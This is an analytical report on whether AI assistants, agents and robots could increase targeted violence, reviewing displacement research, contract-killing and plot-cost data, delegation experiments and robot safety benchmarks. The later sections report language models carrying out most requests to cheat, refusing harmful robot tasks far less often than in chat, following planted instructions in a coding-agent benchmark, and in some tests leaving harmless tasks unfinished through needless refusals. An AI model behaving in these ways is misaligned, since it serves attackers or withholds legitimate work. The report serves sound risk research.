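The most studied test of displacement among determined attackers began in January 1973, when US airports installed metal detectors. Hijackings of flights from American airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973. The economist William Landes used the pattern up to 1972 to estimate how many hijackings there would have been over the next four years without compulsory screening and with the chance of arrest unchanged. He estimated 41 to 67 more than the 11 that took place. His forecast covered only hijackings, so it does not show whether would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack.

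Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied whether attackers switch methods, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from earlier numbers of every type, and added terms for the start dates of six policies to estimate whether a policy aimed at one type of attack was followed by changes in the others. Two types are substitutes if attackers use more of one when the other becomes harder, and complements if they rise and fall together.

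Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. When US embassies were later fortified, fewer buildings were seized, but assassinations again increased in the long run. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes a one-for-one shift from hijacking to other complicated operations, such as kidnapping, with no change in the total number of incidents. Sandler has also argued, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), that attacking people instead of facilities may have meant fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people. Such a shift to more harmful attacks would be malign displacement.

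Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated hijackers by motive. They assembled 1,101 attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003, and analysed 826 from the period up to 1985, when records were most complete. In their main model, they estimated how policies and the circumstances of one attempt affected the number of days until the next. They found that the measures introduced in early 1973 reduced new attempts, and that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after it made hijacking a crime in 1970. But the policies significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist motive.

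The fall in hijackings cannot be credited to metal detectors alone. Within about a month of their installation, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and the US aviation authority required police at passenger checkpoints. The three changes came too close together to separate, so Dugan and colleagues coded them as a single variable.

Hsu and Apel (2015) studied terrorist organisations that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors, since these were the groups most likely to switch to other attacks. Using the Global Terrorism Database, they tested for breaks in the trends of these groups' other attacks, by method, type of target and weapon. They found displacement in some respects and diffusion of benefits in others. Following the same groups is a better test of displacement than comparing worldwide totals, which can rise because unrelated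 groups become active. However, the database starts in 1970, so it covers only about three years before the change.

Dugan and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with substitution on the scale that Enders and Sandler describe, because terrorists cannot have moved out of hijacking in large numbers if terrorist hijackings did not fall. Terrorist hijackings may have fallen, but with too few cases for Dugan and colleagues to detect the drop. The data sets also differ, since Dugan and colleagues' covers hijackings of every kind and Enders and Sandler's covers terrorism that crossed national borders. Or the rise in kidnappings and assassinations after 1973 may have had other causes, such as new conflicts and new groups, and coincided with the metal detectors by chance.

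Pooling the studies does not show whether tighter airport security reduced attacks overall or only changed their form. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five of them in a 2006 review, which CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings* summarises. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the net effect was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with complete substitution or with a modest fall or rise in total attacks. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they largely analyse the same history and do not independently confirm one another.

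The evidence is stronger for the hijackers who were not terrorists. A kidnapping would not have helped someone who seized an aircraft to reach Cuba, and many such people probably gave up. An organisation that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners had several other methods available. Whether people switch seems to depend more on whether another method would serve the same purpose than on their determination alone.

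### Do protected targets suffer deadlier attacks?

Counting incidents can miss a change in how much harm each one does. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes how Hsu and McDowall (2017) used 31 years of terrorism data to examine whether securing a target affects how deadly attacks on it are. Security could make those attacks deadlier if it discouraged only the least capable attackers, or if the remaining attackers prepared more thoroughly. It could also make the attacks less deadly by stopping attackers sooner or keeping them further from their victims.

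Attackers seem to adjust their methods to the defences they face. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, an analysis of attacks in more than 150 countries between 1970 and 2016, found that militants used suicide attacks more often against hard targets than against others. This complicates comparisons of protected and unprotected places, because the attack methods differ as well as the protection.

The answer depends on the measure, as two studies of American targets after September 2001 illustrate. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether stronger security inside the United States had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found no support for that prediction. But *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), by the same researchers, found that the share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%.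 Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the increase was 18 percentage points rather than 41, which suggests that the wars there account for much of it.

Even the remaining increase does not necessarily mean more deadly attacks. If 23 of 100 attacks kill someone, and better security then prevents 64 of the 77 that would have killed nobody, 36 attacks remain and 23 of them are deadly. The deadly share rises from 23% to 64%, although the number of deadly attacks has not changed.

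### When a method opens instead of closing

Nearly all of this research is about methods that became harder to use, whereas AI may make one easier. The simplest assumption is that making a method easier reverses the effect of making it harder. Suppose that blocking a method leads 30 of its 100 users to switch to another and the other 70 to give up. If the method became available again and the same people returned to it, 70 of the 100 would be people who would otherwise not have attacked. Anyone who cites the reviews' evidence of limited displacement to argue that security works should therefore also expect a new method to attract some new attackers.

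Adding a new method is unlikely to have exactly the opposite effect of closing an old one. The COPS Office guide says displacement is limited partly because offenders prefer methods they know and need time to learn others. For the same reason, existing attackers may be slow to adopt a new method. Someone who switched when an old method closed may also have become skilled at the replacement and have no reason to go back.

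AI assistants might weaken this effect of unfamiliarity. By helping with unfamiliar tasks, they could make it easier for people to adopt a new method and for blocked attackers to find an alternative. Displacement could then become more common than it was in the reviews, whose evaluations predate such assistants. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that the 26% figure will stay the same.

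The effect of making a new method available is also harder to study than the effect of blocking an existing one. Airport screening began on a known date, so researchers could compare the years before and after it. AI systems improve in small steps and spread unevenly, and defenders respond as this happens, so researchers have no single date for a similar comparison.

Research on newly available methods is scarce, but hijacking before 1973 is a close example. It was technically possible long before it was common, and it became common as the knowledge that it could work spread. There were never more than ten hijackings a year worldwide until the mid-1960s, but there were 35 in 1968, and in 1970 there were 64 on flights from outside the United States alone. Dugan and colleagues link the growth partly to the example of earlier hijackers, who reached Cuba before it treated hijacking as a crime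 or, in one famous case in November 1971, escaped with a ransom.

Robert Holden modelled this imitation in 1986 using American data from 1968 to 1972, and Dugan and colleagues report his results. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. Unsuccessful attempts had no such effect. Dugan and colleagues also found that attempts increased after several successes close together. At two further attempts per success, extortion hijackings would keep multiplying if more than half succeeded and die out if fewer than half did, so a small improvement in the success rate could greatly change the number of attempts.

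Imitation is consistent with the idea that a new method brings in new people, but doesn't prove it. Hijackings may have clustered because the same political events prompted several people at once. Holden also counted only hijackings, so we can't tell whether some imitators would otherwise have committed a different crime. And a method with a famous success attracts attention that an obscure technical improvement may not.

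### Why the number of new attackers matters

An invented example shows how much depends on who adopts the method. Suppose there are 100 attempted attacks a year and 40% succeed, which gives 40 successes. A new AI-assisted method then appears, succeeds 60% of the time, and is used in 20 attempts:

| Who uses the new method | Attempts by old methods | All attempts | Successes by old methods | AI-assisted successes | All successes |
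|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 existing attackers who switched | 80 | 100 | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| 10 who switched and 10 new attackers | 90 | 110 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 20 new attackers | 100 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 52 |

The count of AI-assisted successes is 12 in every case, although the true increase is 4, 8 or 12. The count equals the increase only if every user is a new attacker.

A new method can also reduce the total number of successful attacks. Attackers might choose a less effective method because they trust it too much or like the idea of acting from a distance. If all 20 attackers switched to a method that worked only 30% of the time, there would be 6 successes by the new method and 32 by old ones. The total would fall to 38, even though investigators could point to six successful attacks involving AI.

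In general, if *n* attempts use the new method, the change in successes is:

**change = n × (new success rate − share who switched × old success rate)**

If the new method succeeds more often than the old one, the number of successful attacks rises whatever share of its users switched from the old method. If it succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 40% for the old method, the number doesn't change when three quarters of its users switched, because 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If only half of its 20 users had switched, the total would still rise from 40 to 42, because the ten new people would add three successes and the ten who switched would have one fewer.

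The conclusion can reverse again if the methods differ in harm per success. Suppose all 20 attackers switch to the 60% method, but each of its successes does half as much harm as an ordinary one. The 44 successes would then do as much harm as 38 ordinary ones, less than the original 40.

The share who switched is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because it depends on what each attacker would have done without the new method. A trial could offer participants a choice of methods, but it could not show how many people outside the trial would begin to consider violence. Attack records offer indirect evidence, because attempts by the old methods would fall from 100 to 80 if everyone who used the new method had switched, and would stay at 100 if nobody had.

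That clue is hard to use because the number of attempts varies by chance from year to year. If attempts occur independently at an average of 100 a year, the count will differ from 100 by more than ten in about three years out of ten, even if the underlying rate stays the same. A fall from 100 to 90 in a single year would therefore not be unusual. Several years of data would make a lasting change easier to see, but in that time the AI systems, the defences and the reasons people attack would also have changed.

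## Can AI agents and robots separate the attacker from the attack in space and time?

A new method is most likely to attract new attackers if it removes something that had been stopping them, such as the need to be at the scene. Fishman, who previously led Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, argues that AI, together with better robots and sensors, will let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Cinder, which provides safety infrastructure to AI developers.

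Governments hesitate to use autonomous weapons because a machine may hit the wrong target, waste expensive equipment or cause political and moral damage. Fishman expects these concerns to restrain terrorists less, so a system too unreliable for an army could still be useful to them. He compares this with programming, where AI has helped people with no training build working software, and he thinks raising the ability of the least skilled matters as much as raising that of experts. He is especially concerned about open-weight models because no company watches how people use them.

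Fishman expects terrorists to take a while to adopt these tools. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaeda still preferred web forums to social media, and three years later the switch was well under way. In his experience, terrorist groups adopt technology later than American students but earlier than large government bureaucracies. He adds that the wars in Ukraine and the Levant show that autonomous weapons are "still a work in progress". Even so, he thinks attacks with these tools are inevitable and likely within the next few years.

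He gives no estimate of how many attacks AI would add, and his historical example may be too easy a case. Moving from a web forum to a social network costs nothing and takes no manual skill, but a lone actor would have to buy, set up and maintain a machine that acts in the physical world without an organisation's money or a colleague's help.

### What attackers could already do from a distance

Most lone actors attack close to home. Marchment, Bouhana and Gill (2020), in *Lone Actor Terrorists*, measured the straight-line distance between home and target for 122 attacks by 70 people in Europe and the United States. Attacks became rarer with distance, a pattern called distance decay that criminologists also find in burglary and other ordinary crime. In a summary of the study, Marchment and colleagues report that 70% of the European attacks took place within five miles of the attacker's home.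 American attackers travelled further. Attackers who had met members of a wider network face to face were over four times more likely to travel more than ten miles.

Terrorists as a whole show a different pattern. Smith (2008), in *Distance From Terrorist Residence to Target (All Groups)*, found that 44% of 423 terrorists lived within 30 miles of their targets, but 29% lived more than 810 miles away. Groups can pay to send people on long journeys, which may explain the difference. However, the two studies cover different countries and are only roughly comparable.

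There are two explanations for why lone actors stay close to home: travel takes effort, and people attack places they already know, often because their grievance began there. If effort is the main reason, a tool that works at a distance would greatly widen the choice of victims, since a 50-mile radius covers a hundred times the area of a five-mile radius. If familiarity is the main reason, a remote tool would change much less. The FBI's active-shooter cases favour the second explanation, because nearly three quarters of those attackers had a connection to the place they attacked.

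But both data sets include only people who went ahead with an attack. They leave out anyone who gave up because the intended victim lived too far away, and a remote tool might enable some of those people to attack. Travel distance also doesn't measure how far removed an attacker is from the harm. Someone who attacks a neighbour in person travels almost no distance but must still face the victim and the police, a confrontation that a remote tool could remove.

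Attackers could harm people from far away long before AI. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people between 1978 and 1995, mostly without being present. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) describes him as exceptionally isolated and capable for a lone actor. If remote attacks were rare because few people had his skill and patience, Fishman's point about helping the least skilled would be a serious concern.

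Swatting takes far less skill. The caller reports a false emergency so that armed police go to a victim's home. In December 2017, Tyler Barriss made such a call from Los Angeles about a house in Wichita, Kansas, more than a thousand miles away. A police officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no part in the online dispute that led to the call. A judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison. Alan Filion, a teenager from California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, according to the US Justice Department.

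These cases put the baseline for remote harm well above zero. They also suggest how distance can affect the factors in the expected-harm formula. One swatter made hundreds of attempts, whereas the lone assassins in the Secret Service study rarely made more than one. But a swatter has little control over what happens after the call, and the person who died in Wichita was not the one Barriss meant to frighten. Deaths from swatting are rare, so a large rise in attempts can come with very little physical harm per attempt. To credit AI with making remote harm possible, researchers would have to show what it adds to what people can already do by telephone.

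### Delegation and psychological distance

Distance can also be psychological. A person who would not do something themselves may be willing to have it done, as people who hire attackers already are. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this idea on cheating, a milder act, in 13 experiments. They reasoned that people are deterred from cheating because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that this deters them less if they can get a machine to cheat without telling it to.

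In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one to six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to do it for them in one of three ways. The second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The results were almost the same in both:

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant chose | Approximate share who were honest | Share who would count as honest if they chose at random |
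|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Each number to report | 95% | Almost 0% |
| By a program following rules | What to report for each possible roll | 75% | Almost 0% |
| By a program trained on examples | One of three sets of examples | 50% | 33% |
| By a program given a goal | One of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% | 14% |

Honesty fell steeply as the instructions became vaguer. The categories may overstate the fall, as the last column, which is not part of the original analysis, shows. Only one of the seven goal settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose carelessly would usually have counted as a cheat. Carelessness cannot explain all of it, because Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they analysed the numbers reported instead of these categories. In the second experiment, about half of the participants chose to delegate,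 whichever kind of program they were offered, so the options that made cheating easier did not attract more people.

Later experiments compared delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a machine and a person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a version based on tax evasion, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants intended machine agents to declare a slightly smaller share of their income than human agents (82.9% versus 85.0%).

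The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Explicit instructions not to misreport reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so the rates are out of date. But the comparison shows that replacing a human accomplice with a machine can remove the safeguard of a possible refusal, even when people's requests stay the same.

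These results probably do not predict violence. The participants were ordinary Americans competing for at most 60 cents, and nobody was hurt. Many people will lie a little for money, but most have strong inhibitions against injuring anyone, and we cannot tell from these experiments how much delegation would weaken those inhibitions. The largest effects also depended on participants being able to stay vague about what they wanted. Someone who tells an agent to injure a particular person has already stated the harm, so the closest comparison is with the written instructions, where the extra cheating was small or absent.

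Attackers may not want distance from the attack. Personal grievances were the most common motive in the FBI's cases, and a person with such a grievance may want the victim to know who is responsible. Almost half of those attackers had considered or attempted suicide, so the chance to act without personal danger may have meant little to them. Distance would matter more to people who intend violence but fear arrest or cannot face a victim. Attack records contain almost no evidence of how many such people there are.

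### Less time to reconsider or be stopped

AI might shorten the time an attacker needs to prepare, which would leave less time for the attacker to reconsider or for others to intervene. Silver and colleagues distinguished planning, which includes deciding to attack, from preparation, which means obtaining what the attack requires. Of the 34 active shooters whose planning time they could establish, 77% had planned for a week or longer. They report that 46% spent a week or longer on preparation. On average, the attackers showed four to five worrying behaviours that other people could have noticed.

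Lone-actor terrorists give even more warning. Schuurman and colleagues coded 198 variables for 55 cases in Europe and North America between 1986 and 2015. Most of these people were poor at keeping their plans secret, and they generally revealed their motives or capabilities months or even years before the attack. The study used cases with unusually detailed information about planning, which may have favoured people who left more traces. One researcher did all the coding, with no formal check of whether another would have agreed.

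A hypothetical calculation shows how much preparation time could matter. Suppose an attack takes eight weeks to prepare, and each week there is a 10% chance that the person gives up or someone stops them. The share who finish preparing is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If AI cuts the time to four weeks, the share is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The number of people ready to attack grows by about half, even though none of them has become more skilled or determined.

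The effect is much smaller if AI saves weeks in which the attacker was unlikely to stop anyway. Suppose the attacker spends four of the eight weeks alone at a computer, with a 2% chance of stopping in each, and the other four dealing with people and practical obstacles, with an 18% chance in each. About 42% finish preparing, much as before. Removing the four weeks at the computer raises this only to 45%. Chatbots and agents can most easily speed up work at a computer, which is probably also the work that friends and police are least able to notice.

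Many warning signs also appear before preparation begins. If people reveal their intentions months or years ahead, many of those disclosures would still occur with faster preparation. But Schuurman and colleagues argue that people usually cannot stay motivated without some sense that the attack is feasible, so quick help could keep a discouraged person going.

Laws that make people wait for a gun are the best-known evidence that a short delay can prevent deaths. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared American states that changed their laws at different times between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that a delay of a few days reduces gun homicides by about 17%, with a smaller reduction in gun suicides. Such a delay does not change who may own a gun, so some of the people it stopped had presumably changed their minds.

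An earlier study of a similar change found much less evidence of an effect. In 1994 the Brady Act introduced background checks and, at first, a waiting period in 32 states that had no comparable rules. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared those states with the rest of the country and found no significant difference in overall homicide or suicide trends, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. The studies cover different years, and Ludwig and Cook mainly evaluated the whole law, whereas the later study concentrated on the delay.

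Even the larger estimate may not apply to targeted violence. A wait of a few days interrupts people who act on impulse, but most active shooters whose planning time is known had planned for longer than that. The research supports the idea that some people change their minds when given time, but it does not show how many more planned attacks would occur if attackers had a week less to reconsider.

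An AI agent could also increase the delay between the attacker's last action and the harm. Someone might give an instruction while angry and leave the agent to continue after the anger had passed. They would then have to act to prevent the harm, whereas in an ordinary attack they could prevent it by not going any further. The delegation experiments did not test whether people withdraw an instruction once they have had time to think.

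### How robots respond to harmful instructions

A human accomplice may refuse to help with an attack, so it matters whether a robot would also refuse. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish purposeful harm, in which someone uses a machine to hurt people, from accidental harm caused by a malfunction or misunderstanding. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, similarly distinguish safety, which concerns random faults, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks, but point out that the same failure can belong to both. Targeted violence is purposeful, but robot tests mostly examine whether a model notices that an ordinary request is dangerous.

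*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would judge various tasks acceptable and feasible for a robot. The models accepted tasks that amounted to theft, intimidation and physical injury when the description did not name the harm. Hundt and colleagues concluded that none of the models was safe to control a robot where people might give it harmful instructions. The models are now old, and no robot carried out the tasks, so the study does not show that a robot could complete them.

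Newer tests give the model control of a machine. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) introduced RoboHarm, five tasks for a two-armed tabletop robot. They gave the tasks to seven leading models, first as text and then as instructions to a robot. In simulation, the models refused 73% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% when they controlled the robot, depending on the method of control. In 612 trials on a real robot, where the models directed the position of its grippers, they again refused 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the text requests but none of the requests when it controlled the physical robot.

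The models were much more likely to refuse a task that looked like violence than to notice a household hazard, a difference the average doesn't show. Only one task was directly harmful, an instruction to stab an object that turned out to be a doll. The other four sounded harmless but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The models refused the doll task in 70 of 118 of these real-robot trials (59%), which leaves a refusal rate of only about 8% for the other four.

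The models' reasons for refusing were not always reassuring. In the doll task, 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Sun and colleagues also found that some models failed to recognise the doll, some identified a dangerous object but did not work out what would happen, and in a few cases a model understood the act and went ahead. Better vision might correct the first kind of failure but not the last. Because stabbing a doll injures nobody, compliance is only weak evidence of what a model would do to a person.

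*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) reported worse results from a benchmark named ArmedAgent. The benchmark gives control of a robot arm to a coding agent, which can write and run programs and read files and email. Its 36 tasks fall into three groups: harmless requests that become dangerous in a particular setting, deliberately harmful requests, and harmless requests during which the agent reads instructions that someone else planted. Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. None of the models refused any task, and between 72% and 94% of episodes ended in an unsafe outcome.

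No model refused, so every episode without an unsafe outcome was a failed attempt. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of unsafe outcomes, 72% at its lowest reasoning effort, but it reached 94% at its highest. This suggests that the lower rates reflected a lack of skill more than caution, and that unsafe outcomes could become more common as models improve unless their safeguards improve too.

But the samples are small and many of the harms are minor. The published percentages imply only eight deliberately harmful tasks, so one task changes that group's rate by 12.5 percentage points. Examples include drawing prohibited images, damaging a computer part and restricting the robot's own movement. Sun and Zhang also ran five of the tasks once each on a real robot arm, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. They treat these trials as evidence that the problem exists outside simulation, not as an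 estimate of how often it occurs.

Not every model becomes measurably less safe when it controls a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous. It kept the information the same and changed only the setting, from a question in a chat to control of a simulated arm. Across 3,920 episodes containing a hazard, the share with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable change.

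This fits Fishman's concern about open-weight models, although nobody in the tests was trying to cause harm. It also shows that a closed model can stay cautious when it controls a machine, sometimes too cautious. Across the two settings where models controlled the arm one command at a time, one text-based and one using the simulator, the two OpenAI models left 20% and 28% of the entirely harmless tasks unfinished, often because they refused or stopped to ask a question.

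ArmedAgent and SayDo both tested GPT-6 Astra. In ArmedAgent, the model reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort, while in SayDo it took an unsafe action in no more than 10% of episodes in any setting. The two studies used different tasks and different software to connect the model to the robot arm, and the model learned of the hazard in different ways. An unsafe rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup and should not be quoted as a fixed property of the model.

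None of these studies measured marginal uplift, because none compared the robot with a person working without AI. An able-bodied adult standing at the table could do nearly everything the robot arms did, faster and more reliably. A robot would add to an attacker's capabilities only if it could act where the attacker was absent or unable to act, which these studies did not test.

### What general-purpose robots can do

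A machine's failure to refuse a task matters only if it can finish the task. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. Each model had 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. An automated grader gave credit for partial progress. The best models released by October 2026 had average scores of 45% to 48%, and the researchers judged them not yet precise or efficient enough to complete such tasks reliably within 40 actions.

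Many failures were physical, such as closing the gripper on nothing, knocking objects off the table or not allowing for the arm sagging under its own weight. The hardest task was standing bottles upright. Models stood up one bottle in 6 of the 180 trials and never managed two, partly because the bottles were awkwardly far from the robot. The stronger models were better at noticing mistakes and recovering from them. With more time they would probably have finished more tasks, but even the fastest needed about a minute for each stage of a task.

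The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026 (95% confidence interval 36 to 60 days). Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and the score can double only once more from 48% because it cannot exceed 100%. Researchers would need harder tasks to tell whether the underlying ability kept growing at that rate.

Leet and colleagues summarise other 2026 experiments, which had mixed results. In one, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks such as assembly and folding a towel, but took tens of minutes. In another, it outperformed all 40 published robot-control systems in simulation, but the researchers stopped testing it on real robot arms after 33 trials because its unsafe commands had damaged the equipment.

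These robots also had their arms fixed to a table, with the objects already in reach. Someone would have to install such a machine beside the victim, which defeats the purpose of staying away. A machine that moves by itself could separate attacker and victim. But in Anthropic's tests in July 2026, which included a four-legged robot, direct control by a language model was still unreliable. Fishman expects drones to be the most likely means of attack, and specialised software can guide a drone without a general-purpose model. The results from robot arms are therefore weak evidence for or against his forecast.

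## Do AI agents make attacks cheaper, or attackers harder to identify?

People have long paid others to commit violence for them, so an attacker doesn't need a robot to stay away from the attack. An AI agent might make hiring people cheaper by finding and managing them, and it might conceal who gave the order. Either change would increase the risk only if cost or the fear of being identified had been holding potential attackers back.

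### What plots cost before AI

Most jihadist plots in Europe were already cheap before AI could help anyone plan one. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and press reports to study 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks between 1994 and 2013. Three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, counting travel, training and materials but not ordinary living expenses. Only three cost more than $20,000, including the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The most common source of money was members' own wages, benefits and savings, and 19 of the cells paid for everything themselves.

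These totals are probably a little low, because Oftedal counted the costs of a foiled plot only until it was stopped. But a small budget did not prevent attacks. Of the cells that financed themselves, 53% carried out their plans, compared with 21% of those with outside support. Having less money presumably didn't help them, but Oftedal points out that these cells were also smaller, had simpler plans and had no financial ties to known terrorists that might have exposed them. ICCT (2017), a research centre in The Hague, adds that Islamic State and similar groups kept attacks cheap so that their poorest supporters could take part.

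Still, in almost a third of Oftedal's cases, the cell was short of funds or its members had financial troubles. One man said he had agreed to bring a bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda bought his plane ticket, although Oftedal warns that some plotters may have mentioned poverty to excuse themselves. The study covers only the best-documented plots, so it cannot show how many people gave up early because they couldn't afford to continue. Those who got as far as a serious plot usually didn't have much spending for AI to reduce.

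### Hiring someone to kill

Contract killing is the closest older equivalent of delegating an attack to an agent. *Contract Killings in Australia* (Mouzos and Venditto, 2003) examined cases known to police between 1989 and 2002, which involved 163 intended victims, 69 of whom died. In the failed attempts where police knew the price, the average was about 16,500 Australian dollars, and ten buyers had offered 5,000.

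British prices were similar. Birmingham City University's *Shadowy World of Britain’s Discount Hitmen Revealed in New Study* reports that the criminologist David Wilson and his colleagues searched newspaper archives and found 27 contract killings between 1974 and 2013. The average fee was £15,180, according to the University of Brighton, and the lowest was £200, paid to a teenager. Pacific Standard's *How Do Hitmen Operate?* quotes another British researcher's view that most paid killings are for "very small sums" considering the risk.

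The Australian figure is an average of amounts offered, often to someone who then went to the police, so it may not be what a capable killer would have charged. Mouzos and Venditto knew the amount paid in only nine of the 66 completed incidents, and those nine payments ranged from 2,000 to 50,000 dollars.

Paying a hitman did not guarantee a killing. The Japan Times (2014) reports that a significant proportion of the British hitmen lost their nerve or bungled the job, but gives no rate. We can't calculate one from the Australian data either. In that data, 94 of the 163 intended victims survived, but police learn of a failed plot mainly when somebody reports it, so failed plots that police never heard about are missing.

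One Australian case was the political assassination of a member of the New South Wales parliament, whom a gunman shot dead outside his home in 1994. The court heard that earlier attempts had failed because the men hired for them were incompetent or could not bring themselves to kill him. Two accomplices testified in return for immunity. The court convicted the man who had ordered the killing out of political ambition and acquitted the alleged gunman.

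Buyers without criminal connections were the most likely to be caught. Police identified the instigator in 74 of the 77 incidents in which the killing was prevented, usually after a witness came forward. That rate is high partly because unreported attempts never entered the data. Of the 66 completed incidents, 34 remained unsolved. All three killings that followed the end of a relationship were solved, while 80% of those linked to organised crime were not. Mouzos and Venditto suggest that people inside criminal networks know where to find a proficient killer, and that those around them are afraid to talk. Outsiders with the same money had no reliable way to hire a competent killer or keep others from talking.

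Recruiting has become easier since then, without much need for AI. Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses the term "violence as a service" for criminal networks that outsource attacks to people they recruit online, often teenagers. In April 2025 it set up a taskforce against the practice, GRIMM, and police in the participating countries arrested 193 people over the next six months. Europol classed 84 of them as recruiters, 63 as people who had carried out or planned violence, and only six as instigators. One instigator can order many attacks, so we can't tell from these numbers what share of instigators police catch. But the number of recruiters suggests that recruiting takes a lot of labour, some of which an AI agent might do.

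### Could an agent find and manage accomplices?

An attack requires skill, time and trust in other people, as well as money. An agent could save its user time and supply some of the skill. It could also do an accomplice's computer work, without the risk that the accomplice backs out or tells a friend. But when the work is physical and no suitable machine exists, the agent has to find a person to do it, and the attacker has to trust that person.

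AI agents can already recruit for ordinary jobs. Fortune (2026) describes experiments by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses. When its café needed a barista, an agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, the staff an agent hired are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection, which an agent acting for an anonymous stranger could not offer.

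Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied a website set up for AI agents to hire people. They collected 303 listings in February 2026, two weeks after the earliest of them appeared. The median payment was $25 per worker. Software had submitted 99 listings, though a person could have been directing it, and only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular location. The listings offered 12,049 places for workers. The paper counts 295 filled places in one passage and gives a fill rate of 0.8% in another, but on either figure almost all the places stayed empty. One of the researchers completed a small task and was never paid, which gives workers little reason to trust such an employer even for harmless work.

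Managing people who have already agreed to help is a separate skill. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, hired two workers in Cairo and had GPT-6.1 Sol direct them by chat for five shifts in October 2026. The goal was to make as many USB desk lamps as possible from bought parts, with a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds. The workers put in 38 hours between them and made two lamps, although assembling one took only five to ten minutes once the parts were in one place.

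Ahmed and Khalil blame the model's decisions more than outside problems. The model bought one lamp stand from a shop that had five, then spent days failing to find others. Rides and a courier accounted for about two thirds of the money spent. As for the outside problems, 12 of the workers' 19 first requests to shops for a particular item failed because the shop did not have enough of the right kind. The model also made about 60 calls and emails to get prices but got nothing usable, partly because its email and phone tools worked badly.

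Ahmed and Khalil then simulated the first two shifts. Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp in the simulation without advice, and 9.2 with a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them. With the same advice, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.6. Local knowledge therefore seems to have been a large part of what the models lacked, but the advice was based on Sol's earlier mistakes and may have helped Sol more than it would help other models.

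None of this work measured whether an agent can get strangers to run physical errands more cheaply or reliably than a person can. Measuring that would require a control group in which human organisers arrange the same errands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on who is responsible when a worker hired by an AI agent commits a crime, calls the subject under-researched. An agent's success with errands would also be weak evidence that it could get people to commit violence, because someone who will buy a lamp stand for a stranger may refuse to hurt anyone and may call the police.

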